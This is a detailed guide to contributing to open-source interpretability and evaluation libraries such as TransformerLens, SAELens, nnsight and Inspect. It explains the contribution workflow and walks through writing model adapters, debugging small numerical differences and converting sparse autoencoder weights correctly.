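# Contributing to open-source interpretability and evaluation libraries as a way to learn

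## The libraries and the path of a contribution

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Most open-source projects also accept changes from strangers if the maintainers approve them. AI safety research depends on a handful of such projects. Interpretability libraries let researchers inspect and alter a trained model's internal computations, and evaluation libraries run a model on a set of tasks and score its answers. People who want to work on AI safety but have neither a supervisor nor a job in the field are often advised to pick one of these libraries, find something broken or missing in it, and fix it.

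Judging that advice takes some knowledge of what the libraries do, who runs them, and how a proposed change reaches users.

### Activations and hooks

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. It then outputs a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The model's weights are the numbers set during training, which stay the same for every text, while its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular text. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from weights and activations what procedure the model has learned.

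A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to one point in this computation. When the model reaches that point, the software passes the activation to the function. The function may record the activation or return a replacement, which the model then uses in the rest of the computation.

Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who wrote TransformerLens, gives a first example in the library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. He runs GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, on a sentence of 33 tokens and measures a loss of 3.999. The loss is higher when the model's predictions of the next token are worse. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has twelve attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Nanda then uses a hook to set the values of one head in the first layer to zero. The loss rises to 5.453, so that head evidently contributes to the model's predictions.

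His second example replaces activations where the first deleted them. In one sentence John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to somebody; the model should continue with "John", and the logit for "John" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by 4.276. In a corrupted copy John does the giving, and the gap becomes −2.738. Nanda stores every activation from the first run, which is what interpretability researchers mean by caching. He then runs the corrupted sentence again and again, each time using a hook to put back one stored activation, and computes

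recovered share = (patched gap − corrupted gap) / (clean gap − corrupted gap)

A value of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer. This technique, called activation patching, traces the decisive information here to the second mention of a name, where it stays until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the end of the sentence. These results depend on the library returning the right numbers from the right places, and much of the work on such a library goes into making sure that it does.

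### Five libraries and the people who run them

TransformerLens gives many different models a common set of names and hook points, so a researcher can write an experiment once and run it on different models. Nanda wrote it after he left Anthropic's interpretability team. He had found plenty of software for using and training models but very little for studying their internals, and he borrowed much of the interface from Garcon, a tool Anthropic had built for its own staff. The project's recommended citation credits Nanda and Joseph Bloom and is dated 2022. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain the library. Nanda's notebook, which uses an older interface, lists the number of available models as more than 40. Version 3 loads over 9,000, from more than 50 architecture families, because it works directly with models in the format of Hugging Face, the main public host for open models.

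SAELens is for training and studying sparse autoencoders. A single number inside a model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites them as a few active features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature will mean one thing. The code was first kept under Bloom's personal account on GitHub, the site where all five projects keep their code, and Bloom and Chanin (2024) named themselves as its maintainers in *SAELens*. It is now under the Decode Research organisation, and the current citation adds Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong. SAELens shares people and some history with TransformerLens, which once had its own code for running sparse autoencoders. The TransformerLens maintainers removed that code in version 2.0 and moved it to SAELens.

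With nnsight, the researcher writes ordinary Python inside a block of code called the trace, without registering hooks. The code is written as if the model's internal values were already available, and the library carries out the instructions as the model runs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) compares the two styles with an example that sets three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to a high value so that the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes six lines with the hooks in PyTorch, the software underneath most neural networks, and three with nnsight.

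The team works mainly at Northeastern University and also runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that executes the same traces on models too large for a researcher's own machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and his co-authors looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those since February 2023 still used small models that scored under 40 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Their paper lists twenty authors, which is the closest published figure to a contributor count for nnsight, since its package page doesn't give one. The front pages of TransformerLens and SAELens don't give one either.

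The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, created the evaluation framework Inspect and released its code in May 2024. In UK AISI's documentation, *Inspect*, an evaluation has three parts: a dataset of inputs with target answers, one or more solvers that get an answer out of the model, and a scorer. The introductory example tests whether a model can keep track of what people believe. In one question, the model must say where Hannah will look for a sweater after she moves it from a bucket to a pantry. The solvers prompt the model to reason step by step, answer, and criticise its own answer. The scorer then uses a model to compare the result with the target, "pantry".

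JJ Allaire, who created Inspect while on UK AISI's technical staff, has since founded Meridian Labs. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, a post that UK AISI published on 13 November 2024, Allaire counted over 50 contributors to Inspect. By June 2026 there were more than 240, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Some of them work for other evaluation groups. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has built its evaluation platform on Inspect and contributes code back.

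Inspect Evals is a collection of benchmarks that people have written for Inspect, but it is a separate project with different maintainers. The two are easy to confuse because their code sits in the same government account on GitHub and the Inspect Evals package lists UK AISI as its author. Jay, head of technology and standards for the collection, corrected this confusion in a forum comment. At that time, Arcadia Impact ran Inspect Evals under contract to UK AISI. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package page of 23 November 2026, lists Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the maintainer.

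The collection has grown quickly. Allaire announced dozens of evaluations in 2024, with code from more than a dozen users. Arcadia Impact's *inspect evals*, a request for funding, put the number above 90 in September 2025, and UK AISI put it above 200 by June 2026. On 8 May 2026 the project stopped accepting code for new evaluations, and it now lists benchmarks that their authors host elsewhere. Its maintainers explain the change in Inspect Evals' *About the Register*.

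### What counts as a contribution

A maintainer is a person who decides what enters a library, reviews changes, makes releases and answers users. A contribution is anything that someone else gives the maintainers to improve the library, and many contributions are not code.

The smallest kind of contribution is a bug report, which describes a problem in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Reports for Inspect Evals should also include the log files from the failing run. Documentation changes are the next smallest. In Nanda's notebook, for example, the text above the first experiment describes zeroing head 7, but the code zeroes head 8, and a newcomer who notices can correct the digit. A contributor may also write a test, a short program that runs part of the library and fails if the result is wrong.

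A bug fix makes the code work as intended, while a feature lets the library do something new. In *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, a report posted on Manifund, a funding site for small projects, a developer describes seven months of both kinds of work and counts 56 merged changes across the Inspect family, including 28 in Inspect itself and 25 in Inspect Evals. The features included support for Google's computer-use model and a way to edit scores.

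A port is a reimplementation of a published model, method or benchmark inside a library. Unlike the other kinds of contribution, a port already has a right answer, because it must match an existing version, called the reference implementation. Examples include an adapter that brings a new model into TransformerLens and a benchmark rewritten for Inspect. The SAELens maintainers invite smaller ports, such as a loader that reads sparse autoencoders from another library's files.

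The last two kinds of contribution, review and maintenance, produce little new code. A reviewer checks other people's changes for mistakes before a maintainer has to. Maintenance means keeping the library working as the software around it changes, and dealing with users. Arcadia Impact described its share of maintenance as bringing contributed evaluations up to standard and then adjusting them in response to user feedback.

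### From issue to release

Suppose someone runs a mathematics benchmark from Inspect Evals and notices that the scorer rejects the answer "1,000" because the dataset has "1000". The first step is to search the project's page for an existing report and, if there is none, open an issue (a public report of a bug or request). Most people now have to stop there, because by November 2026 Inspect Evals accepted code only from contributors it had approved beforehand. Suppose this person has approval.

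Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* describes the next steps. The contributor assigns the issue to themselves, copies the code to their own machine, and installs the project's development tools. They then write the fix, probably a line or two that strips commas before the comparison. They also add a unit test, which checks a single piece of logic. This one gives the scorer "1,000" and fails unless the scorer accepts it. The contributor must also run the benchmark from start to finish on a few samples with a real model and, where relevant, read the transcripts, because a scorer can pass its unit test and still score real model answers incorrectly.

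The fix will raise some models' scores, so results from before and after it will not be comparable. The maintainers therefore ask contributors to give the task a new version number whenever a change could affect results or how users call the benchmark.

The contributor then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code that stays open to comment until a maintainer merges or closes it. Automated checks immediately run the project's tests on a remote server and look for inconsistent formatting and for code that passes the wrong type of data from one function to another. Small differences between projects can confuse newcomers. In TransformerLens' *Contributing*, the maintainers ask people to write tests with tiny models, some with a single layer, because the servers have no graphics processors and even GPT-2 runs slowly on them. They also ask for thorough documentation of any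 new feature, and the checks run any examples in it, so one wrong example can make the whole pull request fail. SAELens contributors can first run all the checks on their own machines with one command.

After the automated checks, the change goes through code review, where reviewers read, question and correct it before anyone merges it. In Inspect Evals, a language model writes the first review, which the contributor should act on, and a human reviewer usually follows within a couple of days. For the comma fix, the reviewer might ask what happens to "1,5", which in much of Europe means one and a half. The contributor has to answer, change the code or defend it. Reviewers sometimes make small corrections themselves, but the maintainers say they cannot find and fix everything.

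When the reviewer is satisfied, a maintainer merges the pull request into the main copy of the code. Most users install numbered releases from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, so they get the change only when a maintainer publishes the next release. Inspect Evals 0.30.0 and nnsight 0.8.4 both appeared on PyPI on 23 November 2026.

The TransformerLens maintainers reserve issues for concrete matters and suggest that anyone planning a substantial change discuss it with them on Slack before writing it.

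### The case for contributing

The usual advice packs several claims into one. Taken apart, there are four, and the argument needs all of them:

1. The work exercises skills that alignment research uses, alignment research being the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.
2. The contributor gains those skills, and not only the project.
3. Outsiders can see the result and trust it.
4. The project gains more than it spends.

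The two claims need different kinds of evidence, so the following sections test them separately. The first is about content. Adding a model to TransformerLens and studying that model both require knowing which number comes out of which part of it. It is less obvious whether fixing an installer or tidying a function signature also requires knowledge needed to study a model. The second claim is about learning, and it can be false even if the first is true, for instance when a coding agent, an AI system that writes and submits code with little human input, does the part that would have taught the contributor something.

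The third premise is about employers and grant-makers, who must decide how much they can infer about a person from their merged pull request. The fourth is about maintainers. A reviewer who spends an hour on a fix that would have taken ten minutes to write has lost fifty minutes, unless the contributor comes back and does more.

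## Adding a model to TransformerLens and checking that it is right

Adding a model to TransformerLens looks like good evidence for the first premise, that library work exercises the skills of alignment research. The contributor has to find out what each part of the model computes and then show that the library gives the same numbers as the original. The contributor's share of this work changed in April 2026, when version 3 began to load models differently.

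### Why version 2 fell behind

Nanda built TransformerLens around a single transformer class, HookedTransformer. When a researcher loaded GPT-2 or Llama, the library took only the trained weights and ran them through HookedTransformer, with settings for the variations that model needed. This let the same experiment run on different models, but Nanda admits in TransformerLens' *Getting Started* that the shared implementation is hard to read, and he sends newcomers to a separate, cleaner version of GPT-2 first.

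Under this design, whoever added an architecture had to reproduce its forward pass, the computations from tokens to logits, inside the shared class. A mistake usually produced slightly wrong numbers and no error message. Many of the mistakes involved rotary position embedding, which marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that depends on that position. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists a correction to the constant that sets these angles for Llama 3.1 in version 2.8.1 and another fix to Llama's rotary embedding in version 2.15.1. Anyone who studied the affected models between those releases was studying something slightly different from what Meta released.

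When Bryce Meyer became the primary maintainer, he talked to about a dozen users and heard two complaints about models. His *TransformerLens 2.0* reports that many people did not know how to add one, and that nothing guaranteed the library's logits matched Hugging Face's. He wanted every new model to come with logits that proved the match, but he thought that was too much to ask of volunteers without a tool to compute them. Version 2.8.1 added a notebook by Curt Tigges for comparing logits.

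Support for OLMo, a family of open models, shows how long one addition could take. According to the commit log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, the final change built on two earlier pull requests and credits six co-authors. The log's entries include a correction to the type of normalisation, the discovery that OLMo 2 normalises after each component where most models normalise before it, and at least eight fixes to code formatting. By the time Meyer sought funding on Manifund to replace the whole system, version 2 could load about 200 models.

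### What version 3 changed

In his announcement of version 2, Meyer listed three possible solutions: a wrapper around Hugging Face's own models, plugins that people could publish separately, and a more modular system of settings. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the answer. He later started building the wrapper, which Jonah Larson finished and released on 17 April 2026 after taking over as primary maintainer that February. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls having to map every architecture into one implementation the biggest pain point of the earlier versions.

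The wrapper, TransformerBridge, runs Hugging Face's code for the model and attaches hooks to it, so nobody has to rewrite the forward pass. Architectures name and arrange their parts differently, so each one needs an adapter, a class that maps its parts onto the library's standard names. All Llama models of the same design can use the same adapter. Larson released version 3 with 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families when Meyer released version 2.

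For some architectures, the bridge still reimplements the attention step, because researchers who want to see inside an attention head need numbers that Hugging Face's code computes and throws away. The old kind of bug can come back in that code. In summer 2026, according to the TransformerLens commit log, the adapter for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave logits that were off by up to 13.6 because the bridge had Llama's rotary embedding convention built in. ERNIE rotates neighbouring numbers together, whereas Llama pairs each number with one half a vector away.

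The wrapper also makes the library depend on Hugging Face's releases. In *AGENTS.md*, TransformerLens' file of instructions for coding agents, the maintainers warn that any minor release may rename or move the parts that adapters point to. Version 3 needs less new code for each architecture than version 2 did, but its maintainers must recheck old adapters whenever Hugging Face changes the underlying code.

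### Writing an adapter

The contributor begins by reading two Hugging Face files for the architecture, one with the model code and one that defines the model's settings. In TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*, the maintainers ask contributors to read every function in these files that builds or runs the model. They consider coding before understanding the architecture the biggest waste of time in the process.

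Most of the adapter depends on which kind of normalisation the model uses, how it represents position, and whether its MLPs have gates. Normalisation keeps the activations at a steady scale. An MLP is a small network in each layer that processes each token on its own, and a gate is an extra set of weights that controls how much of each number passes through. TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Analysis Guide* arranges these questions as a decision tree for choosing which existing adapter to copy.

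The next step is the mapping itself. Some entries for Llama-style models and GPT-2, taken from TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*, look like this:

| Part of the model | TransformerLens name | Llama-style name | GPT-2 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | embed | model.embed_tokens | transformer.wte |
| Stack of layers | blocks | model.layers | transformer.h |
| Query weights | attn.q | q_proj | inside c_attn |
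| MLP input weights | mlp.in | up_proj | c_fc |
| Last normalisation | ln_final | model.norm | transformer.ln_f |
| Output to logits | unembed | lm_head | lm_head |

The contributor then writes rules for reshaping the attention weights. An attention head turns each token into a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it to decide how much of each value to copy. Hugging Face usually packs the weights of all heads into one matrix, while TransformerLens keeps a separate block for each head because researchers study heads one at a time.

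Suppose a model has activations 512 numbers wide and 8 heads of 64 numbers each. Hugging Face stores its query weights as a 512 × 512 matrix, which the adapter must convert to an 8 × 512 × 64 array. Many recent models share keys and values between heads to save memory. If this model has only 2 sets of keys, its key matrix is 128 × 512 and should become 2 × 512 × 64. An adapter that does not pass on the number of key sets will divide the 128 rows among 8 heads and produce an 8 × 512 × 16 array. This raises no error during the conversion, but the contributor gets a confusing shape error later.

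A reshaping mistake can also produce no error. GPT-2 stores queries, keys and values in one matrix, in that order, but CodeGen, an older model for writing code, stores the values before the keys. Someone who copies GPT-2's rule for CodeGen gets arrays of the right shape with the wrong contents.

Finally, the contributor registers the adapter so that the library can find it. The project's documents differ on how many files this involves. The specification lists two, the creation guide three, and the TransformerLens contributing guide four. For example, according to the contributing guide, the library rejects a model as unsupported if its entry in the architecture list is missing, even though its adapter exists.

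Since version 3, a contributor can publish an adapter in their own package instead of opening a pull request, as TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* describes. TransformerLens detects the adapter as soon as a user installs the package. A newcomer can therefore do the work without a maintainer's approval, but won't get a maintainer's review.

### Tests and pass marks

A new adapter needs a unit test and a parity test. The unit test builds the adapter from made-up settings, loads no weights, and runs quickly. The parity test loads a small real model and checks that the bridge and Hugging Face produce the same logits.

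The rule in TransformerLens' *Architecture Unit Test Suite Guide* is to keep a unit test only if a realistic bug in the adapter would make it fail and no other test would catch that bug. Suppose one line of the adapter sets the normalisation type to "RMS". A test that checks whether the type is "RMS" fails only when somebody edits that line, so it doesn't catch realistic bugs. A test that checks which rows of a combined matrix become queries, which become keys and which become values would catch the CodeGen mistake.

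Contributors without a new model to add can start by writing adapter tests. *Add phi tests* (TensorCruncher, June 2026) covers the adapter for Phi, Microsoft's family of small models. TensorCruncher listed the tests that the new guidelines might rule out, gave a reason for keeping each one, and offered to remove them. Larson merged the pull request. *Test llama architecture adapter* (indrayani21) modelled its tests on those for CodeGen and included a check that the library can find the Llama adapter. Under the current guide, contributors should leave that check out because one test already covers it for all adapters.

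The contributor then runs a program that loads a real model next to the bridge and scores the bridge in phases. TransformerLens' *Model Registry* gives the pass marks:

| Phase | What the program checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logits match Hugging Face's | 100% |
| 2 | Hooks fire and gradients flow | 75%, and logits and loss must match |
| 3 | The model still works after weight processing | 75%, and logits and loss must match |
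| 4 | Generated text is coherent | 50%, but a lower score only adds a note |
| 7 | Images (only for models that accept them) | 75% |
| 8 | Audio (only for models that accept it) | 75% |

The scores need interpretation, especially in phase 4. The adapter for M2M100, a translation model from Meta, scored only 38.6 there, even though it generated exactly the same tokens as Hugging Face's version. The score was low because the program had not told the model which language to translate into, which M2M100 requires. The maintainers also warn that a small model can pass every phase with a mediocre score in phase 4 and still have a bug in its adapter.

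A model can be supported in TransformerLens without having been verified. The maintainers suggest running the verification program on models of up to 7 billion parameters, because larger ones need more memory than most contributors have. For MiniMax M2, which has more than 100 billion, the project checked the adapter on a tiny model of the same design with random weights and listed the real models as not yet verified. Someone with access to large machines could make a useful contribution just by running the program on them.

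### A difference of 0.001

Suppose a contributor has written an adapter for a Llama-like model and the parity test fails. Given the same tokens, the bridge and Hugging Face produce logits that differ by at most 0.001. The difference could come from a small bug or from rounding errors that accumulate over the model's billions of operations. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* points out that the two look the same until someone measures them.

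The contributor should first run both implementations under the same conditions, using 32-bit numbers and the plain version of attention, because the faster versions can hide bugs. Dropout, a training technique that randomly deletes activations, should be off. Under these conditions the maintainers usually see differences below 0.00005, and they treat 0.0001 or more as suspicious. In a common 16-bit format, rounding alone can produce differences of almost 0.01, so a difference of 0.001 would not be evidence of a bug.

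So 0.001 is suspicious here, but suspicion isn't proof. The cheap test is to repeat the comparison with 64-bit numbers on both sides. The observed difference is roughly

difference ≈ b + C × ε

where b is the effect of any bug, ε is the machine precision (the gap between 1 and the next number the format can represent), and C measures how much rounding error the model's computations accumulate. C hardly depends on the number format, but ε does. It is 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵², or about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, for 64-bit numbers.

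If there is no bug, b is zero and C is about 0.001 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁷), or roughly 8,400. In 64 bits the difference should then fall to about 8,400 × 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 2 × 10⁻¹². If a bug caused the difference, b stays the same and the difference remains about 0.001.

The difference may also shrink in the 64-bit run but stay well above 10⁻¹². This can happen because some models convert numbers to 32 bits for one step, often the step that turns attention scores into proportions, whatever format the user has chosen. If only one of the two implementations does this, some of the rounding error remains.

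In this example the difference remains 0.001, so there is a bug. To find where it starts, the contributor runs both versions on a single token and compares the activations after the embedding and after each layer. The embeddings match exactly but the first layer's outputs differ, so the bug is in that layer. If the first difference had appeared after layer 17, the contributor would look at what is special about that layer.

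Hugging Face does not return the intermediate results within a layer, so the contributor attaches hooks to its code to get them. The disagreement turns out to begin at the very first step, the normalisation. Llama-style models use a version that computes

output = w × x / √(mean(x²) + e)

Here x is the vector of activations, w is a set of learned weights, and e is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In Hugging Face's code, Llama stores this constant as variance_epsilon, and most other models store it as eps. If the adapter gives the wrong name, the bridge may use a default instead of the model's own value.

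Suppose the model's constant is 10⁻⁶, the default is 10⁻⁵, and the mean square of the activations is 0.01. The bridge then divides by √0.01001 instead of √0.010001, which makes the output about 0.045 per cent too small. The same relative error on a logit of 2 is about 0.0009. The extra precision did not help because the constant is equally wrong in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. When the contributor corrects the name and reruns both comparisons, the difference falls to the level of rounding.

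Real adapters produce errors of this size. The FalconMamba model normalises some of its internal values at a point where similar models do not. Its adapter comes with a test that hides the setting that turns this step on. The difference from Hugging Face then rises from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to more than 0.001, which shows that the step is needed and that the comparison can detect when it is missing.

Starting with one token also narrows the search for errors. A lone token can only attend to itself, so its attention proportion is 1 whatever the scores are, and errors in position or attention scores cannot appear until there is a second token. If the two versions agree on one token but disagree on five, the contributor should check position and attention scores first. In the adapter for GLM-4.7-Flash, the bridge read a setting that determines how rotary embedding pairs its numbers but never applied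 it, and one component was off by about 0.005. The fix also corrected the same step for DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same setting.

### When every layer agrees

Comparing layers misses some bugs because Hugging Face's code hides them. Gemma, Google's family of open models, multiplies its token embeddings by the square root of the activation width, which is 48 for a width of 2,304. Hugging Face's code does this while the model runs, and the bridge runs the same code, so the layers match and phase 1 passes.

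The problem appears when a researcher turns on compatibility mode, which rewrites the weights into a form that is easier to analyse. For example, it merges each normalisation's learned weights into the matrices next to it and removes constant offsets that don't affect the predictions. This processing uses the stored weights, which do not include the factor of 48, so the processed model is wrong unless the adapter first multiplies that factor into the embedding weights. Cohere's models have a similar factor that scales the logits, which the adapter should multiply into the output weights.

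A model with this bug passes phase 1 but does worse in phases 3 and 4. The contributor can confirm that weight processing is the cause by turning it off and checking that the difference disappears. Turning on the processing steps one at a time then shows which one introduces the error.

Many models expect a start-of-text token at the beginning of every text, but others do not, so the library needs the right setting for each model. The settings file for Cohere's tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, has this token switched off, but the tokenizer adds it anyway. A contributor who trusts the settings file will give the model text without the token it saw in training. Comparisons that feed the same tokens to the original model and the TransformerLens version will still match, and only the generated text will get worse. Phase 4 cannot fail a model, so the verification program may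 not catch the mistake. The maintainers advise running the tokenizer on the word "hello" and checking whether the first token is the start-of-text token. They also advise against copying the setting from a related model, since a chat version may use the token when its base version doesn't.

Sometimes the Hugging Face results used as the reference are unstable. Bamba, an IBM model, generated text through the bridge that differed from Hugging Face's in the last token, although the bridge's numbers were identical to those of the model it wrapped. Hugging Face's own results for a tiny test version varied by 0.019 depending on whether the code reused stored results from earlier tokens. The two most likely next tokens were 0.0027 apart, so this variation was enough to change which one was chosen. The contributor had to measure both the variation and the gap to know there was nothing to fix.

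### Keeping old code working

Other people's research code depends on the library, so a contributor has to think about what a change will break. In version 1, maintainers sometimes renamed things without warning, and Meyer found that old demonstrations no longer ran. With version 2 he adopted semantic versioning, a convention in which the version number indicates how risky an upgrade is. After 2.1.0, a release that only fixes bugs is numbered 2.1.1, and one that adds a feature is numbered 2.2.0. If the maintainers remove anything that users' code might call, they must move to 3.0.0.

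The maintainers also remove features in two steps. They first deprecate a feature, meaning it still works but users should stop relying on it, and then delete it at the next major version. Meyer deprecated two small features in version 2.0, and Larson removed them in 3.0. Version 3 also renamed many hook points. The activations entering the first layer used to be called blocks.0.hook_resid_pre and are now blocks.0.hook_in, but the old name still works as an alias. Larson writes that aliases take time to maintain and may disappear in version 4.

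HookedTransformer is deprecated too, but for now the library contains both it and TransformerBridge. The maintainers ask anyone who changes a feature in one to make the matching change in the other in the same pull request, because mismatches between the two have caused many bugs. A newcomer who fixes something in HookedTransformer may therefore have to learn how TransformerBridge does the same thing.

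Version 3 also changed a default, and aliases can't cover this change. HookedTransformer processed the weights whenever it loaded a model, whereas TransformerBridge keeps the original weights unless the user turns on compatibility mode. Some analyses depend on this processing, as the TransformerLens migration guide explains. One is direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each part of the model adds to a particular token's logit. A researcher who changes only the line that loads the model can get different attributions without seeing any error.

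### Which research skills the work uses

Writing an adapter requires reading an architecture closely, a skill that interpretability researchers need for the same models. They also need numerical debugging. A researcher who patches activations into a model has to know whether a small effect is real, and the 64-bit comparison is one way to find out. The rule for unit tests teaches the habit of asking whether a result could have come out differently, which is useful in experiments too.

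How much of this a contributor practises depends on the model. The maintainers describe adapter work as mostly bookkeeping, and that seems right for a model that closely resembles Llama, where the contributor copies the Llama adapter, changes some names and runs the checks. The difficulty comes from exceptions such as ERNIE's rotary embedding or Gemma's scaling factor. Version 2 demanded more of contributors, who all had to reproduce the forward pass. The switch to adapters made the library more useful to researchers but made a typical contribution less instructive. In April 2026, Larson was already working on a tool that has Claude, Anthropic's AI model, draft the adapter.

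Adding a model does not involve choosing a research question or designing an experiment to answer one. Hugging Face's logits define the right answer before the contributor starts. When Meyer, one of the two maintainers, took over, he had nearly 15 years of experience as a software engineer and wrote that he was not a researcher. Larson, the other, had spent a decade building business software. Both could run the project and add models to it without having led interpretability research, which suggests that the work does not require research judgement and gives little reason to expect that it develops it.

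Nanda's patching experiment from the previous section shows the difference between writing an adapter and designing an experiment. An adapter author makes sure that a hook in layer 7 of GPT-2 returns that layer's activations, and that putting them back changes the right numbers. Someone else had to come up with the experiment's second sentence, in which John gives away the milk instead of Mary.

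## Turning published methods into shared code in SAELens and nnsight

Someone who adds a published method to a library often has only a few equations in a paper and perhaps a file of trained weights, whereas an adapter's author always has Hugging Face's logits to match. The equations leave out details that the inventors took for granted, such as whether they rescaled the data first, and the contributor has to recover them. Sparse autoencoders are a good example, because several research groups have published them and each made its own choices.

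### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x of a model's activations at one token, which for Google's Gemma 2 2B is 2,304 numbers, and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and 16,384 features is a common size. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of f are zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus the offset b_dec.

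Training looks for weights that make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is column i of the decoder, ‖dᵢ‖ is its length (norm), and λ sets how strongly active features are penalized. The penalty includes the column's length because otherwise training could halve every feature value and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Older versions of SAELens offered other ways to prevent this, including keeping every column at length 1.

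### Loading an autoencoder that another group trained

The SAELens maintainers expect most users to load autoencoders rather than train them. To load another group's autoencoder, SAELens needs a loader, a function that reads the group's file and converts the weights to SAELens' conventions. Anyone can write a loader and pass it to SAELens without asking a maintainer.

Suppose a feature's decoder column in the file has length 2, and the loader should give every column length 1 so that feature values are comparable. If the feature has the value 3 on some token, it adds a vector of length 6 to the reconstruction. When the loader halves the column, the value must double to 6 to keep that vector the same. The loader does this by doubling the feature's row in W_enc and its entry in b_enc, since doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output.

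Some autoencoders use JumpReLU, which sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. The threshold must also double.

| Quantity | In the file | After loading |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the decoder column | 2 | 1 |
| Feature's value on this token | 3 | 6 |
| JumpReLU threshold | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Length of the vector added to the reconstruction | 6 | 6 |

The recipe can fail for TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest values on each token and set the rest to zero. For example, suppose k = 1 and there are two features, one with value 3 and a column of length 1, the other with value 2 and a column of length 2. With the weights as they are in the file, the first feature has the larger value and is kept. After rescaling, the values are 3 and 4, so the second is kept instead and the reconstruction changes. The contributor therefore has to find out whether the group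 accounted for column lengths when ranking the features.

Maintainers can get conversions wrong even for their own files. The SAELens release notes (2025) include a September fix to "properly convert old SAELens TopK SAEs on load".

Loaders also have to handle differences in file layout. According to the SAELens changelog, the maintainers made several small fixes to support Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma models. They corrected file paths, wrote a clearer error message for a wrong identifier, and fixed what one entry calls "hook z weirdness". Hook z is TransformerLens' name for the outputs of the attention heads, which it keeps separate for each head, but an autoencoder needs a single vector.

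### Mistakes that raise no error

Input scaling is an easy convention to miss. Some groups multiply all activations by a constant s before training, so that vectors of d numbers have an average length of √d and the same training settings work on different layers. For Gemma 2 2B the target length is 48, so if the raw activations have an average length of 96, s is 0.5.

Suppose the loader's author doesn't know about s and feeds in raw activations. For simplicity, let b_dec be zero. One feature should compute 5 − 2 = 3, where −2 is its entry in b_enc, but it computes 10 − 2 = 8. Another should compute 1.5 − 2, which ReLU turns into 0, but it computes 3 − 2 = 1, so it is on when it should be off. Every array still has the right shape, so the program runs.

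The correct loader can build the constant into the weights:

ReLU(W_enc (s x − b_dec) + b_enc) = ReLU(s W_enc (x − b_dec / s) + b_enc)

It multiplies W_enc by s and divides both W_dec and b_dec by s, so that the reconstruction comes out at the raw scale. With s = 0.5, decoder columns of length 1 become length 2, and the loader can then rescale them as in the table. Together, the two steps leave W_enc and W_dec exactly as the other group published them and double only the offsets and any thresholds. Comparing only those two matrices with the original file therefore won't show whether the loader is correct.

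Two measurements catch most of these errors. One is the reconstruction error as a share of the variance in the activations:

unexplained share = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − average x‖²

The other is the average number of active features per token, called L0. A contributor needs both. If the loader halves the decoder columns but doesn't double the encoder, the same features are active and L0 doesn't change, but the reconstruction covers only half the distance from b_dec to x. If the autoencoder was nearly perfect and b_dec is close to the average activation, the unexplained share rises from about 0 to about 25 per cent.

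Forgetting to double the JumpReLU threshold has the opposite effect. In the original file, a feature that computed 1 was off because its threshold was 1.25. After rescaling, it computes 2, which is above the unchanged threshold, so it turns on. L0 rises, but the reconstruction may hardly change because the extra features add only small vectors.

The published figures are useful only if the contributor measures under the same conditions. On Hugging Face, ShayanShamsi described in *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match* loading a Gemma Scope autoencoder whose file name gives an average L0 of 68. The first token had 5,245 active features and the next 63 had about 100 each, so including the first token raises the average to about 180. Researchers usually leave out the start-of-text token because its activations are unlike those of other tokens.

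That still leaves a gap between 100 and 68. ShayanShamsi had used an autoencoder trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to read activations from the chat version. This is a plausible cause, although the kind of text matters too. The gap is not by itself evidence of a bug in the loader, and the contributor would have to repeat the measurement on the base model before changing any code.

The way the researcher loads the language model can also cause a mismatch. TransformerLens can subtract an average from the weights that write into a model's running activations. In models like GPT-2, this changes the activations that the autoencoder reads but not the logits, because a later normalisation removes the average. A parity test on logits, like those for adapters, would therefore miss the mismatch. The SAELens training guide says it is often best to turn the subtraction off.

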